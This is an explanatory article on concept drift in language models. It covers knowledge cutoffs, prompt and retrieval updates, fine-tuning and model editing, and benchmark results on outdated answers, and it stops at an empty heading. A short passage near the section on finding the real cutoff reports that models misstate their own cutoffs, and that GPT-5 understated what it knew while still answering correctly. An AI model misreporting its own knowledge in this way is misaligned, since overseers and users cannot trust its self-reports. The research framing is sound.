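# Concept drift in language models: learning new facts in the weights and supplying them in context

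## Why a deployed language model falls out of date, and where an update can go

Concept drift is a change over time in the right answer to the same input. The term comes from machine learning, where a program learns a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Researchers have used it since the 1980s for cases in which the rule changes after the program has learned it. Spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners often face this problem. A malware scanner that does well on programs from around the time of its training does much worse on programs from a few years later, because malware writers change their methods while the scanner stays the same.

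Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have the same problem over a far wider range of subjects. A language model predicts the next word of a text. What it has learned about the world is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to add knowledge to language models, notes that developers typically train a model once, so its knowledge stops at a certain date. Elected officials, prices and tax rules keep changing after that date. A developer who wants current answers can put new facts into the model's context (also called the prompt), the text the model receives when it answers, or add them to the weights by further training.

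### Changed inputs and changed answers

Write $X$ for an input, $Y$ for the right answer to it, and $P_t(X,Y)$ for the probability of meeting that pair at time $t$. The probability splits into two factors:

$$P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$$

Here $P_t(X)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P_t(Y \mid X)$ is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. Dataset shift is any difference between the input-answer pairs in the training data and those that occur in use. It includes covariate shift, where only $P_t(X)$ changes, and concept drift, where $P_t(Y \mid X)$ changes.

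A change of office-holder is the simplest case. On July 5, 2024, Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the United Kingdom. For the same input, "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?", $P_t(Y \mid X)$ assigned all probability to Sunak on July 4 and to Starmer on July 6.

A new rule can change the correct answers across a whole task. In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A patient with a reading of 135/85 had no hypertension under the old definition and has it under the new one. A program that still uses the old threshold will mislabel every reading between the two, and nothing in the records will show the error. If the definition had stayed the same and a clinic had taken on many older patients, the program would have received more high readings,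 which is a change in $P_t(X)$, but its rule would still have been correct. The election changed one answer and whatever follows from it, whereas the new threshold changed the label for a whole range of inputs.

Whether the correct answer to a question drifts depends on whether the date counts as part of the input. The answer to "Who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in March 2023?" will always be Rishi Sunak. Answers drift because people leave the date out of their questions, so the system has to supply it.

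The classical remedy for drift in a small classifier is to monitor its error rate and, when the rate rises, retrain on recent examples and discard the old ones. This doesn't suit a language model, because nearly everything in its old training data is still true. Continual learning, the study of models that learn from successive batches of data, has therefore focused mostly on retaining what a model has already learned. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives each task $k$ its own distribution $p(X_k, Y_k)$. It describes the classical goal as fitting the newest task while keeping the total expected loss, a measure of error, low over every task so far.

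Under concept drift, minimising total error over old and new data can give a model the wrong probabilities for every date. Suppose the older data pair the question "Who is the UK prime minister?" with Sunak and the newer data pair it with Starmer, in equal amounts. A model that minimises its total error over both will give each name a probability of one half, which was not the right answer on any date. Somebody therefore has to decide which old knowledge to keep. Wang and colleagues describe research that sorts facts into time-invariant ones for the model to retain, outdated ones to remove and new ones to acquire. The fact that Sunak was prime minister should not be removed entirely, because the model still needs it to answer questions about 2023.

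### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026), the developer's public summary of the model, or model card, lists a cutoff of March 2026, so the model was already about half a year behind when the card came out. According to the card, users may find that the model's knowledge of some domains stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The model builds on its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and newer training data probably updated some subjects while leaving others at the family's original cutoff. If so, a single cutoff date describes the model poorly.

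Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a model released on September 1, 2026, lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Both are June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, five months before the July 2025 training data cutoff given in Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Such gaps probably arise because people keep writing about an event for years, so a collection of web text holds much more about something two years old than about something that happened last month. Anthropic still offered Haiku 4.5 in September 2026, nineteen months after its reliable knowledge cutoff.

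A language model has no internal marker of where its knowledge ends. It processes a question about a later event the same way as any other, and its most probable response may well be the old answer, fluently stated. Researchers have measured how often this happens.

Waiting for the next model is one way to get an update. Google (2026) withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash on October 8, 2026 and now sends its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so applications that relied on the older model got a later knowledge cutoff without being changed. But the model's developer decides when an update comes and what it contains. A hospital with a new discharge policy can't wait for Google to train on it, and would not want to share the policy with Google for training. The hospital would also have to repeat any further training it had done on the old model, but it could give the new model the same policy documents unchanged.

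### A fact in the prompt

Take a model with a cutoff in early 2024. A user asks who the British prime minister is, and the application puts a line of news above the question, to the effect that Keir Starmer took office on July 5, 2024. The model splits all of this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer typically includes an attention step, which for the token at position $i$ computes

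$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Every earlier token $j$ has a value vector $v_j$, and position $i$ receives a share $a_{ij}$ of it. The shares add up to one. A share is large when the query vector $q_i$ lines up with the key vector $k_j$, both of which have $d$ entries. The model gets $q$, $k$ and $v$ by multiplying each token's vector by matrices that are part of its weights. If all goes well, the last position in the question receives a large share of the value vectors for Starmer's name, these go into the vector from which the model predicts the next word, and "Keir" becomes the most probable word.

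Answering the question does not change any matrix in that calculation. The vectors and the shares belong to this one text, and the system discards them afterwards or stores them for a while to save work if the same text comes in again. Hou and colleagues use persistence as the dividing line, since ordinary computation at answering time can improve the reply to a single query but usually leaves the system unchanged. The next user, who asks without including the line of news, gets the answer "Sunak". Machine learning calls this use of the prompt in-context learning, which is a slightly misleading name because the matrices stay the same.

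The prompt also does not switch off what the weights contribute. The layers that raised the probability of "Rishi" before the news still do so, and the model's output reflects both influences. If the prompt states the new fact clearly and the question is plain, the model has a good chance of following the prompt. The outcome is less clear when the relevant sentence is in the middle of two hundred pages, or when the question depends on the new fact without mentioning it.

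The context window also limits how much text a model can take in at once. For Claude Fable 5.1 the limit is a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to roughly 555,000 words. That is enough for several long novels but far too little for a large company's archive. At the list price of $10 per million input tokens, filling the window costs $10 for each question, before any discount for text the system has stored from an earlier request.

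Retrieval deals with this by choosing what goes into the prompt. In the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program splits the documents into passages and computes a vector for each. When a question arrives, the program computes its vector, finds the passages with the nearest vectors, and puts them in the prompt above the question. To update the system, an administrator deletes the old page from the document store and adds the new one. Retrieval also adds a way to fail, because the search may return last year's page and give the model a stale answer with a document to support it. Hou and colleagues trace how such stores have grown into long-term memory systems that a model can also write to, so that information from one session is available in the next. Writing to this memory doesn't change the weights either.

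### A fact in the weights

Training starts with the same forward calculation and then does something with the error. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the standard measure is the next-token cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Keir Starmer", and that after "is" the old model gives "Rishi" a probability of 0.90 and "Keir" 0.02. The loss at that position is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. If the text had continued with "Rishi", the loss there would have been about 0.1.

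The training program next works out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. The last stage of that calculation is easy to follow. Before the model turns its scores for the possible next words into probabilities, the slope for each word's score is its probability, minus one if the word is the correct one. That makes $-0.98$ for "Keir" and $+0.90$ for "Rishi", so the update pushes the new name up and the old name down about equally hard, and barely touches words that were improbable anyway. The program carries these slopes back through all the layers and moves each weight a small step downhill:

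$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One step is rarely enough, so the program repeats the process, often with several wordings of the fact, until "Keir" is the likely continuation.

After that, the change is part of the model, and every user gets it without news in the prompt. But the weights that changed also help the model with other subjects, such as Canadian prime ministers and Sunak's years as chancellor. The new training text doesn't cover those subjects, so the loss has no term that preserves what the model knows about them. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on new data. Hou and colleagues call it the central obstacle of continual learning, and they cite experiments on models of one to seven billion weights in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension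 all got worse as training continued.

The loss is also narrow because it falls when the model predicts "Keir" after those particular words, but doesn't measure whether the model can now tell which party governs Britain. Training may produce that ability as a by-product, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples, commonly questions with their answers. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the matrices:

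$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$W$ is an original matrix with, for example, 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. $B$ has 4,096 rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. With $r = 16$, the two small matrices hold 131,072 numbers, under one percent of the original. Training changes only these two matrices. An engineer can store them in a separate file and remove the correction by leaving that file out, whereas undoing full fine-tuning requires a copy of the old model. The model can still lose old abilities even though $W$ is frozen, because every input that passes through $W$ now also passes through the correction.

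Continued pretraining trains the model on new documents with its original task, predicting the next word. No one has to write questions and answers, so it scales to large collections. Hou and colleagues report a recipe that raises the learning rate again at the start of the new round and mixes in a small share of the old training text. Models of 405 million and 10 billion weights trained this way learned from new collections with almost no decline on the old material. The recipe requires some of the old text, which people who download a finished model usually do not have.

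Distillation replaces the single correct next word with a whole distribution. A "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token, and the training program minimises the gap between them:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \sum_{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<n})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<n})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. In distillation, the teacher can be the same model with the news article in its prompt, and the student is trained to produce the same probabilities without the article. This moves the update from the prompt into the weights. Distillation can also limit how much the update changes the model's output on unrelated text, by using a copy of the model from before the update as the teacher on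 that text and penalizing the student for diverging from it.

The boundary between the two places is somewhat blurry. Some systems use test-time training, in which the model updates some of its parameters or a temporary internal state while answering. Methods called model editing or knowledge editing alter the weights for one chosen fact without a general round of training.

Wang and colleagues compare continual learning, model editing and retrieval. Continual learning can handle large amounts of material, but it gives little precise control, needs heavy computation and requires access to the weights. Retrieval scores well on all of these, and it works with a model that a customer can reach only through a company's interface. Their table simplifies the comparison of computation, though. Adding a page to a store takes little computation, but the longer prompt increases the computation needed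 for every later answer, while a fact in the weights adds none however many people ask about it.

### What counts as having learned a fact

A drop in training loss is weak evidence that a model has learned anything, since it shows only that the model predicts the training text better. Wang and colleagues describe four stricter tests used in the model-editing literature. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the exact input of the edit, and generalization is whether it also does so for rephrasings. Portability is whether the new knowledge carries over to related facts and chains of reasoning. Locality is whether answers to unrelated inputs stay the same. None of these measures whether the fact survives the next update, which may be the most important test for anyone who updates a model every month.

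Recall is stating the fact when asked. A fair test uses wording that did not occur in the training text. It also uses questions the model got wrong before training, since otherwise the training may not be the reason for a correct answer. A test is closed-book if the model must answer from its weights alone and open-book if the relevant text is in the prompt. Recall is easier in an open-book test because the model can often copy the answer.

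Using a fact means drawing correct conclusions from it. After Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister in July 2024, a model should be able to say that the prime minister represents Holborn and St Pancras, not Sunak's seat in Yorkshire. Starmer had held his seat since 2015, so a model with an early-2024 cutoff has very probably met that fact already. It has to combine that fact with the news that he is prime minister, without a training sentence that states the result. A model can recall the new prime minister's name and still fail to do this, and the failure will show only when someone relies on the model to use the fact.

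Retention is whether the model can still recall and use a fact after later updates. If $a_{k,i}$ is the model's accuracy on the facts of update $i$, measured just after update $k$, then accuracy on those facts has fallen by $a_{i,i} - a_{K,i}$ after update $K$. A fact in a document store is retained as long as the document stays there and the search keeps finding it. Under concept drift the measure needs some care, because the developer wants the old score to fall once a fact has been superseded.

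The last criterion is that an update should do no damage elsewhere. The model should score as well as it did before on general skills, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, and on facts closely related to the changed one. A document in the prompt cannot damage the weights, though it can distract the model while it answers. Damage from training is harder to spot, and it is best looked for in related facts, because a test of general skills would miss a model that now wrongly names Starmer as prime minister in March 2023.

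## How models answer when a fact or a rule has changed

Jobs that pass from one person to another make a convenient test because public records give the date the right answer changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) took 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. Each fact has a dated list of holders up to April 2026. The researchers turned these facts into 3,511 questions, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?", and asked six open models with 2 to 9 billion weights to answer them closed-book.

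### Five kinds of answer

Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C ever since, and the question asks for the coach in 2026. For a model with a 2024 cutoff, the coach has not changed since training, so "C" is a stable-correct answer and "A" or "B" is an anachronism. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, the coach has changed. "B", who had the job at the cutoff, is an obsolete-current answer, and "A", who had already left, is stale recall. "D", a name found nowhere in the record, is classed as confabulation, although a gap in Wikidata or an odd spelling can also put an answer in that category.

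The counts below are out of 3,511 answers per model, with each model's cutoff in brackets.

| Model | Stable-correct | Anachronism | Stale recall | Obsolete-current | Confabulation | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Sep 2022) | 279 | 130 | 190 | 165 | 864 | 1,883 |
| Mistral 7B (Sep 2023) | 422 | 279 | 58 | 46 | 395 | 2,311 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Dec 2023) | 538 | 335 | 76 | 81 | 332 | 2,149 |
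| Qwen 2.5 7B (Jun 2024) | 261 | 252 | 18 | 19 | 226 | 2,735 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Jun 2024) | 763 | 545 | 71 | 56 | 135 | 1,941 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Jun 2024) | 352 | 362 | 41 | 29 | 187 | 2,540 |

The last column consists mostly of wrong names for facts that had not changed. These are small models, and many of the questions are obscure, such as who coaches NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian football club, so often the model had no old answer to give. When the fact had changed and the answer was wrong, the model named a real former holder in only 850 of 2,989 cases, or 28 percent. The share is higher for a model that has learned more. It is 27 percent for the smaller Gemma model and 48 percent for the larger, though both have the same cutoff.

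Of those 850 answers, 454 were out of date before training stopped. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 answered Thomas Tuchel, who had left the club in December 2020, well before the model's cutoff.

### Detecting an outdated answer

Most tools for flagging unreliable answers look for uncertainty. Some measure the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next word, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability. Others sample several answers and check whether they agree. Elbadry and colleagues scored such tools by AUROC, the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. The uncertainty and correctness tools averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. An entropy alarm missed 55 percent of the stale recalls, and 31 percent of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

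A formula that never looks at the model did better:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - \tau)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average number of times a year the post changed hands before the cutoff $\tau$, and $t_q$ is the year in the question. A post with three changes in twelve years has $\rho = 0.25$, so its score three years after the cutoff is 0.53. The formula's AUROC was 0.71 on the 92 percent of questions where it can be used.

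The best detector was a probe, a small linear classifier applied to the model's internal vectors as the model begins its answer. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because a late year is itself a clue. The probe scored 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. When only one answer in five could be looked up, the probe caught 63 percent of the outdated facts, the formula 49 percent and entropy 45 percent.

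It is less clear what the probe detects. The vectors cannot contain information from after training, so the signal is presumably something like how often a post changes hands and how old the model's information about it is. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal is specific to each model, because when a fact changed between two models' cutoffs, the probe on the older model almost always gave the higher score. But they trained each probe on its own model's labels, which could account for part of that difference. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of the large commercial models do not have.

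### When the law changes

Legal rules change often. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a study of Thai law, 50.7 percent of 156,650 court decisions cite a provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested how models handle such amendments. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from dated versions of six German statutes, and legal experts kept 312 of them.

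Two models answered 115 legal questions that depend on amendments after November 1, 2024, which is later than either model's cutoff. In one question, a tenant receives notice in February 2025 and objects by email. Until the end of 2024, the German Civil Code required such an objection in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. The table gives the share of answers that got full marks from a judging model, whose marks agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample.

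| | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version of the law | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Retrieval filtered by date | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would get about half of those right. The unaided models did worse than that, which would be expected if they were applying the old rule, because the researchers chose amendments that reverse the result. Neither model got full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. The prompt told them to reply with a fixed refusal when they lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times, and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

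In the retrieval remedy, a program takes the date of the events from the question, discards every version of the statute that was not in force that day, and searches the rest. Letting the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents worked about as well as vector search. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially. Even with the filter, only about half of the answers got full marks for reasoning.

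The other 197 questions must be answered under the old law. For example, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood test on a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge on duty, which was unlawful until an amendment made it lawful that August. Unaided, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right outcome on 35 to 50 percent of such single-provision questions. Date-filtered retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.5 to about 80 percent and ChatGPT-5.2 to 73, but DeepSeek V3.2 only to between 44 and 50. Web search did not improve ChatGPT-5.2's results, and it worked much better on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current text of a statute. A model would also fail these questions if an update simply overwrote the old rule.

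### Why the old answer comes out with confidence

As with Sunak and Starmer, a model trained on conflicting answers gives each a probability that matches its share of the text. When a rule changes after the cutoff, nearly all of the training text states the old rule, so the model gives it nearly all the probability and the entropy is close to zero. This confidence measures how far the training text agreed. The tenant mentions February 2025 but doesn't say that the legislature has acted.

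A model can give an outdated answer even when it has read about a change, if much more of its training text reflects the old rule. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a test of three AI services on 60 cases in Indian contract law. On the settled topics of contract formation, they scored between 80 and 100 percent. On the ten cases about an amendment of 2018 and later developments, ChatGPT scored 70 percent, Perplexity 60 and Meta AI 50, and the errors tended to follow the law before the amendment. Ten cases is very few, but the amendment was years old when the services were tested, so a training cutoff can't explain the errors. They probably come from the decades of judgments and textbooks written under the old law.

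Sometimes a model gives an outdated answer even though the newer fact is in its weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on facts for which they could produce the newer answer. For 4 to 10 percent of these facts, the models preferred the older answer unless the prompt gave a cue about the date. A model also has to assume a date when the question doesn't give one. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), the year that a model associates with the present depends on its training text. In two open models, that year was 2022 or earlier after the first stage of training and 2023 or later after a second stage with different text.

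### Does accuracy fall steadily after the cutoff?

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), models trained on text from a single year have the lowest loss on text from nearby years, and the loss grows with distance in time, faster towards the future than the past. But loss on new text also rises when people take up new subjects or phrases, which changes the inputs but not the right answers.

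Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that whether accuracy falls after a model's training cutoff can depend on how the questions are written. They collected mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step problems from their theorems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers posted after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out key terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three models to fill them in. On these cloze questions, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points, and on an older set of mathematics papers it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

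Rewriting existing questions had a similar effect. After o4-mini reworded a set of programming problems on which performance was known to decline after the cutoff, the decline was no longer clear. The effect was weaker for news questions from Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of cloze questions, but for only 17.5 percent of problems written from the same papers. The sample was only 40 papers, but the gap is large.

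Zhang and colleagues were studying leaked test questions, and they conclude that a fall in accuracy after the cutoff is a fragile sign of leakage. Neither set of questions measures drift, because a theorem published in 2025 was already true in 2022 and no right answer changed. The cloze questions test whether the model saw the abstract in training, and the written problems test its skill at derivation, which it can still apply to results published after the cutoff. The small rise is still unexplained, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results.

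To measure drift, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracks functions from three Python libraries across 29 releases and compares those that stayed the same with those that a release added, removed or altered. On unchanged functions, the models' scores were nearly flat from the oldest release to the newest. On changed functions, scores fell towards the newest releases, and distance from the cutoff did not explain the fall. Even GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in the test, scored lower on changed functions (86) than on unchanged ones (92). Stating the release in the prompt did not help, but adding a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

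How fast a model's accuracy falls depends on how fast the answers change. If a test asks who holds various posts, and a tenth of the posts get a new holder each year, a model that had every answer right at its cutoff will have 90 percent right after one year, 81 after two and 73 after three. If a statute is amended on January 1, accuracy on questions about the amended rule drops once, on that day.

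### Finding the real cutoff

Questions about new events differ again, because an event either appeared in the model's training data or did not. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses this to estimate where a model's knowledge ends. Its 1,713 questions, about seven a week, cover news events from 2021 to 2025 chosen because nobody could have predicted them. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then divides the sequence of grades into stretches with different averages, adding a break only when the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty.

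The average score for xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, in line with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, against a stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model learned about those last two years in a later, less extensive round of training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff in mid-2024, but its score dropped in September 2023. It refused only 32 percent of questions about later events, compared with 95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, so its users would see many more invented answers.

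The date a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about monthly American figures such as inflation, share prices and interest rates, and counted only those that a model could not answer by repeating the previous month's figure. On these, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's breaks come in February and September 2023. A big news story appears on thousands of pages and a single month's exchange rate on few, which may explain the difference.

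Models can misstate their own knowledge cutoffs, so asking them does not replace measuring. Grok-4 gave a cutoff about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B said September 2021, the cutoff of the early ChatGPT models, so it may have repeated an outdated answer learned from web pages about ChatGPT. Models also misjudge whether they know a particular fact. GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the counted financial questions correctly but claimed to know the value only 38 percent of the time, and it was right on 61 percent of the facts it said it did not know. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if on an earlier date, its claims to know the outcome dropped from 39 percent to 1 percent, while its accuracy went from 76 percent to 75 percent.

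## Events of 2024 and 2025, supplied as documents or trained in

Prior and colleagues gave models the amended German statutes in the prompt. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) also trained new facts into a model's weights in *RAG or Learning?*, so their results compare the two methods on the same events.

The collection covers ten fields in which facts change often, among them corporate leadership, sports transfers, product releases and natural disasters. A language model went through Wikipedia's record of 2024 and 2025 and wrote each change as a subject, a relation, an object and a date. In one entry, Bernard Arnault holds the title of world's richest person from January 28, 2024. The collection has 513 entries, dated January 2024 to October 2025, and most subjects have three to seven.

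Liu and colleagues then wrote questions of four types and borrowed a fifth:

- 513 single-date questions, such as who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025. One entry is enough to answer each of them.
- 218 questions that span several dates, such as who held that title at any point in 2024. The answer is Elon Musk, Arnault and Jeff Bezos, and an answer that misses a name counts as wrong.
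- 59 questions that combine several subjects. One asks which company's share surge cost Musk the title on September 10, 2025. The answer is Oracle, because its cofounder Larry Ellison overtook him that day.
- 111 historical questions about events before 2024, such as who was the richest person in March 2014 (Bill Gates).
- 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which show whether an update has harmed the model's general abilities.

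The three models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, with cutoffs between August and December 2023. Liu and colleagues used Llama for all the methods that change weights. The table gives Llama's percentage of correct answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Single date | Several dates | Several subjects | Historical | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 | 46 |
| LoRA | 71 | 4 | 10 | 35 | 40 |
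| ROME (editing) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 45 |
| MEMIT (editing) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 43 |
| WISE (editing) | 11 | 2 | 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Plain retrieval | 80 | 40 | 17 | 11 | 45 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 65 | 47 | 32 | 6 | 48 |
| Chronos | 92 | 64 | 61 | 50 | 51 |

Plain retrieval puts the four entries nearest in meaning to the question into the prompt. Chronos is the method that Liu and colleagues propose.

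LoRA came fairly close to plain retrieval on single-date questions, so training did put most of the facts into the weights. But the trained model could hardly combine them, and answered only 9 of the 218 several-date questions correctly. Errors in recall don't explain a score that low. If the model recalled each name independently 71 percent of the time, it would get three names right in 36 percent of cases and seven names right in 9 percent. More likely, training on separate facts taught the model to answer questions that name one date but gave it little practice at gathering all the facts it had learned about a subject.

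Retrieval does better here because the entries appear together in the prompt, but it is limited by what the search returns. The title of richest person has seven entries, five of them from 2024, and the search returns only four. The search is also poor at distinguishing dates, because the vectors that represent a text capture its subject better than its date. A stronger model helps only a little, since GPT-4o with plain retrieval reached 50 percent on questions involving several dates.

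### Why the historical answers got worse

The unmodified Llama got 51 of the 111 historical questions right. It got 39 right after LoRA fine-tuning and 12 with plain retrieval. The two drops probably have different causes.

The retrieval system's prompt restricts the model to the retrieved facts, and its store contains nothing from before 2024. A question about March 2014 therefore comes with four entries about 2024 and 2025, and the model is not allowed to give the answer it learned in training. GPT-4o started higher and fell further, from 61 percent to 10. A system that kept older documents in its store, or let the model fall back on its own knowledge, would probably lose much less, so the 11 percent reflects this prompt and store more than retrieval in general.

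LoRA caused harm by changing the weights. The training facts attach new names to posts and titles that the historical questions also ask about, and a question about the richest person in 2014 shares nearly all its words with one about 2024. Making "Arnault" more likely after such words also makes "Gates" less likely. The score on the general questions also fell, from 46 to 40 percent, so some of the harm was broader.

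Chronos repairs the historical answers by letting the model's own knowledge back into the prompt. The model first extracts from the question the people or things it mentions and the period it asks about. The search then ranks entries by a mixture of meaning and date:

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \cdot \text{similarity} + 0.25 \cdot e^{-\Delta/180}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of days between the entry's date and the period in the question. An entry inside the period gets the full 0.25 for its date, and one 180 days outside it gets 0.09. The model then generates dated facts about the period from its weights, and the program adds them to the retrieved ones. The model looks for gaps and either runs another search or supplies the missing fact itself. In the Oracle example, it added that Ellison cofounded the company. Finally, the program lists everything in date order, with a separate timeline for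 each person or company, and the model answers from those lists.

Liu and colleagues removed the steps one at a time, using GPT-4o. Without the step where the model writes down what it remembers, the historical score fell from 64 percent to 6 percent. Without the date term in the search, it fell by only 2 points. The score on questions about several subjects depended on nearly all the other steps. It fell by 12 points without the date term and by 20 without the separate timelines, although with 59 questions a 12-point drop is only seven answers.

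The margin warrants some caution because the best method in the comparison is the researchers' own. Chronos lets the model reason step by step before it answers, while the prompt for plain retrieval forbids reasoning, so part of the gain may not come from the timelines. All three models date from 2024. Current models, which reason at length and can run many searches for one question, would probably handle a disordered list of entries better.

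### Editing one fact at a time

The three editing methods in the table calculate their corrections to the weights directly. ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from 2022, treats part of the model as a lookup table. After the attention step in each layer, every token's vector passes through a second step that ends in multiplication by a matrix $W$. When the model reads the last token of a subject's name, that step produces a key vector $k$, and $Wk$ is what the layer then adds about the subject. ROME first searches for a vector $v$ that would make the model finish a sentence with the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the key $k$ produces $v$:

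$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and this choice of $u$ changes the matrix's output for those keys as little as possible. MEMIT solves the same problem for many facts at once and spreads the correction over several layers. WISE leaves the original matrix unchanged and edits a copy. For each question, a rule compares the outputs of the two matrices and uses the copy if the question appears to be about one of the edited facts.

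Llama did not learn the new single-date facts with any of the three editors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overwriting. They explain that the key for "the world's richest person" is much the same whatever date the question gives, so each edit replaces the one before it. In their example, Llama edited with WISE answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates in 2024 on which the record changed, which was correct for two of them.

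Overwriting can't be the whole explanation, because most of the WISE edits seem to have had no effect. If every edit had replaced the previous one, the model would still give the latest entry for each subject. The benchmark has at least 100 subjects, so the score on the 513 single-date questions should have been about 20 percent or more. WISE scored 11 percent, the same as the unedited model, and came within about a point of it on every other kind of question. Musk also held the title when Llama's training data ended, so the unedited model would probably have given the same five answers.

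ROME lowered the model's single-date score, and its historical score fell from 46 percent to 11 percent. Each correction to a matrix slightly disturbs the others, and 513 corrections appear to have been too many. The general score hardly changed, perhaps because picking one of several printed options is easier than recalling a name.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

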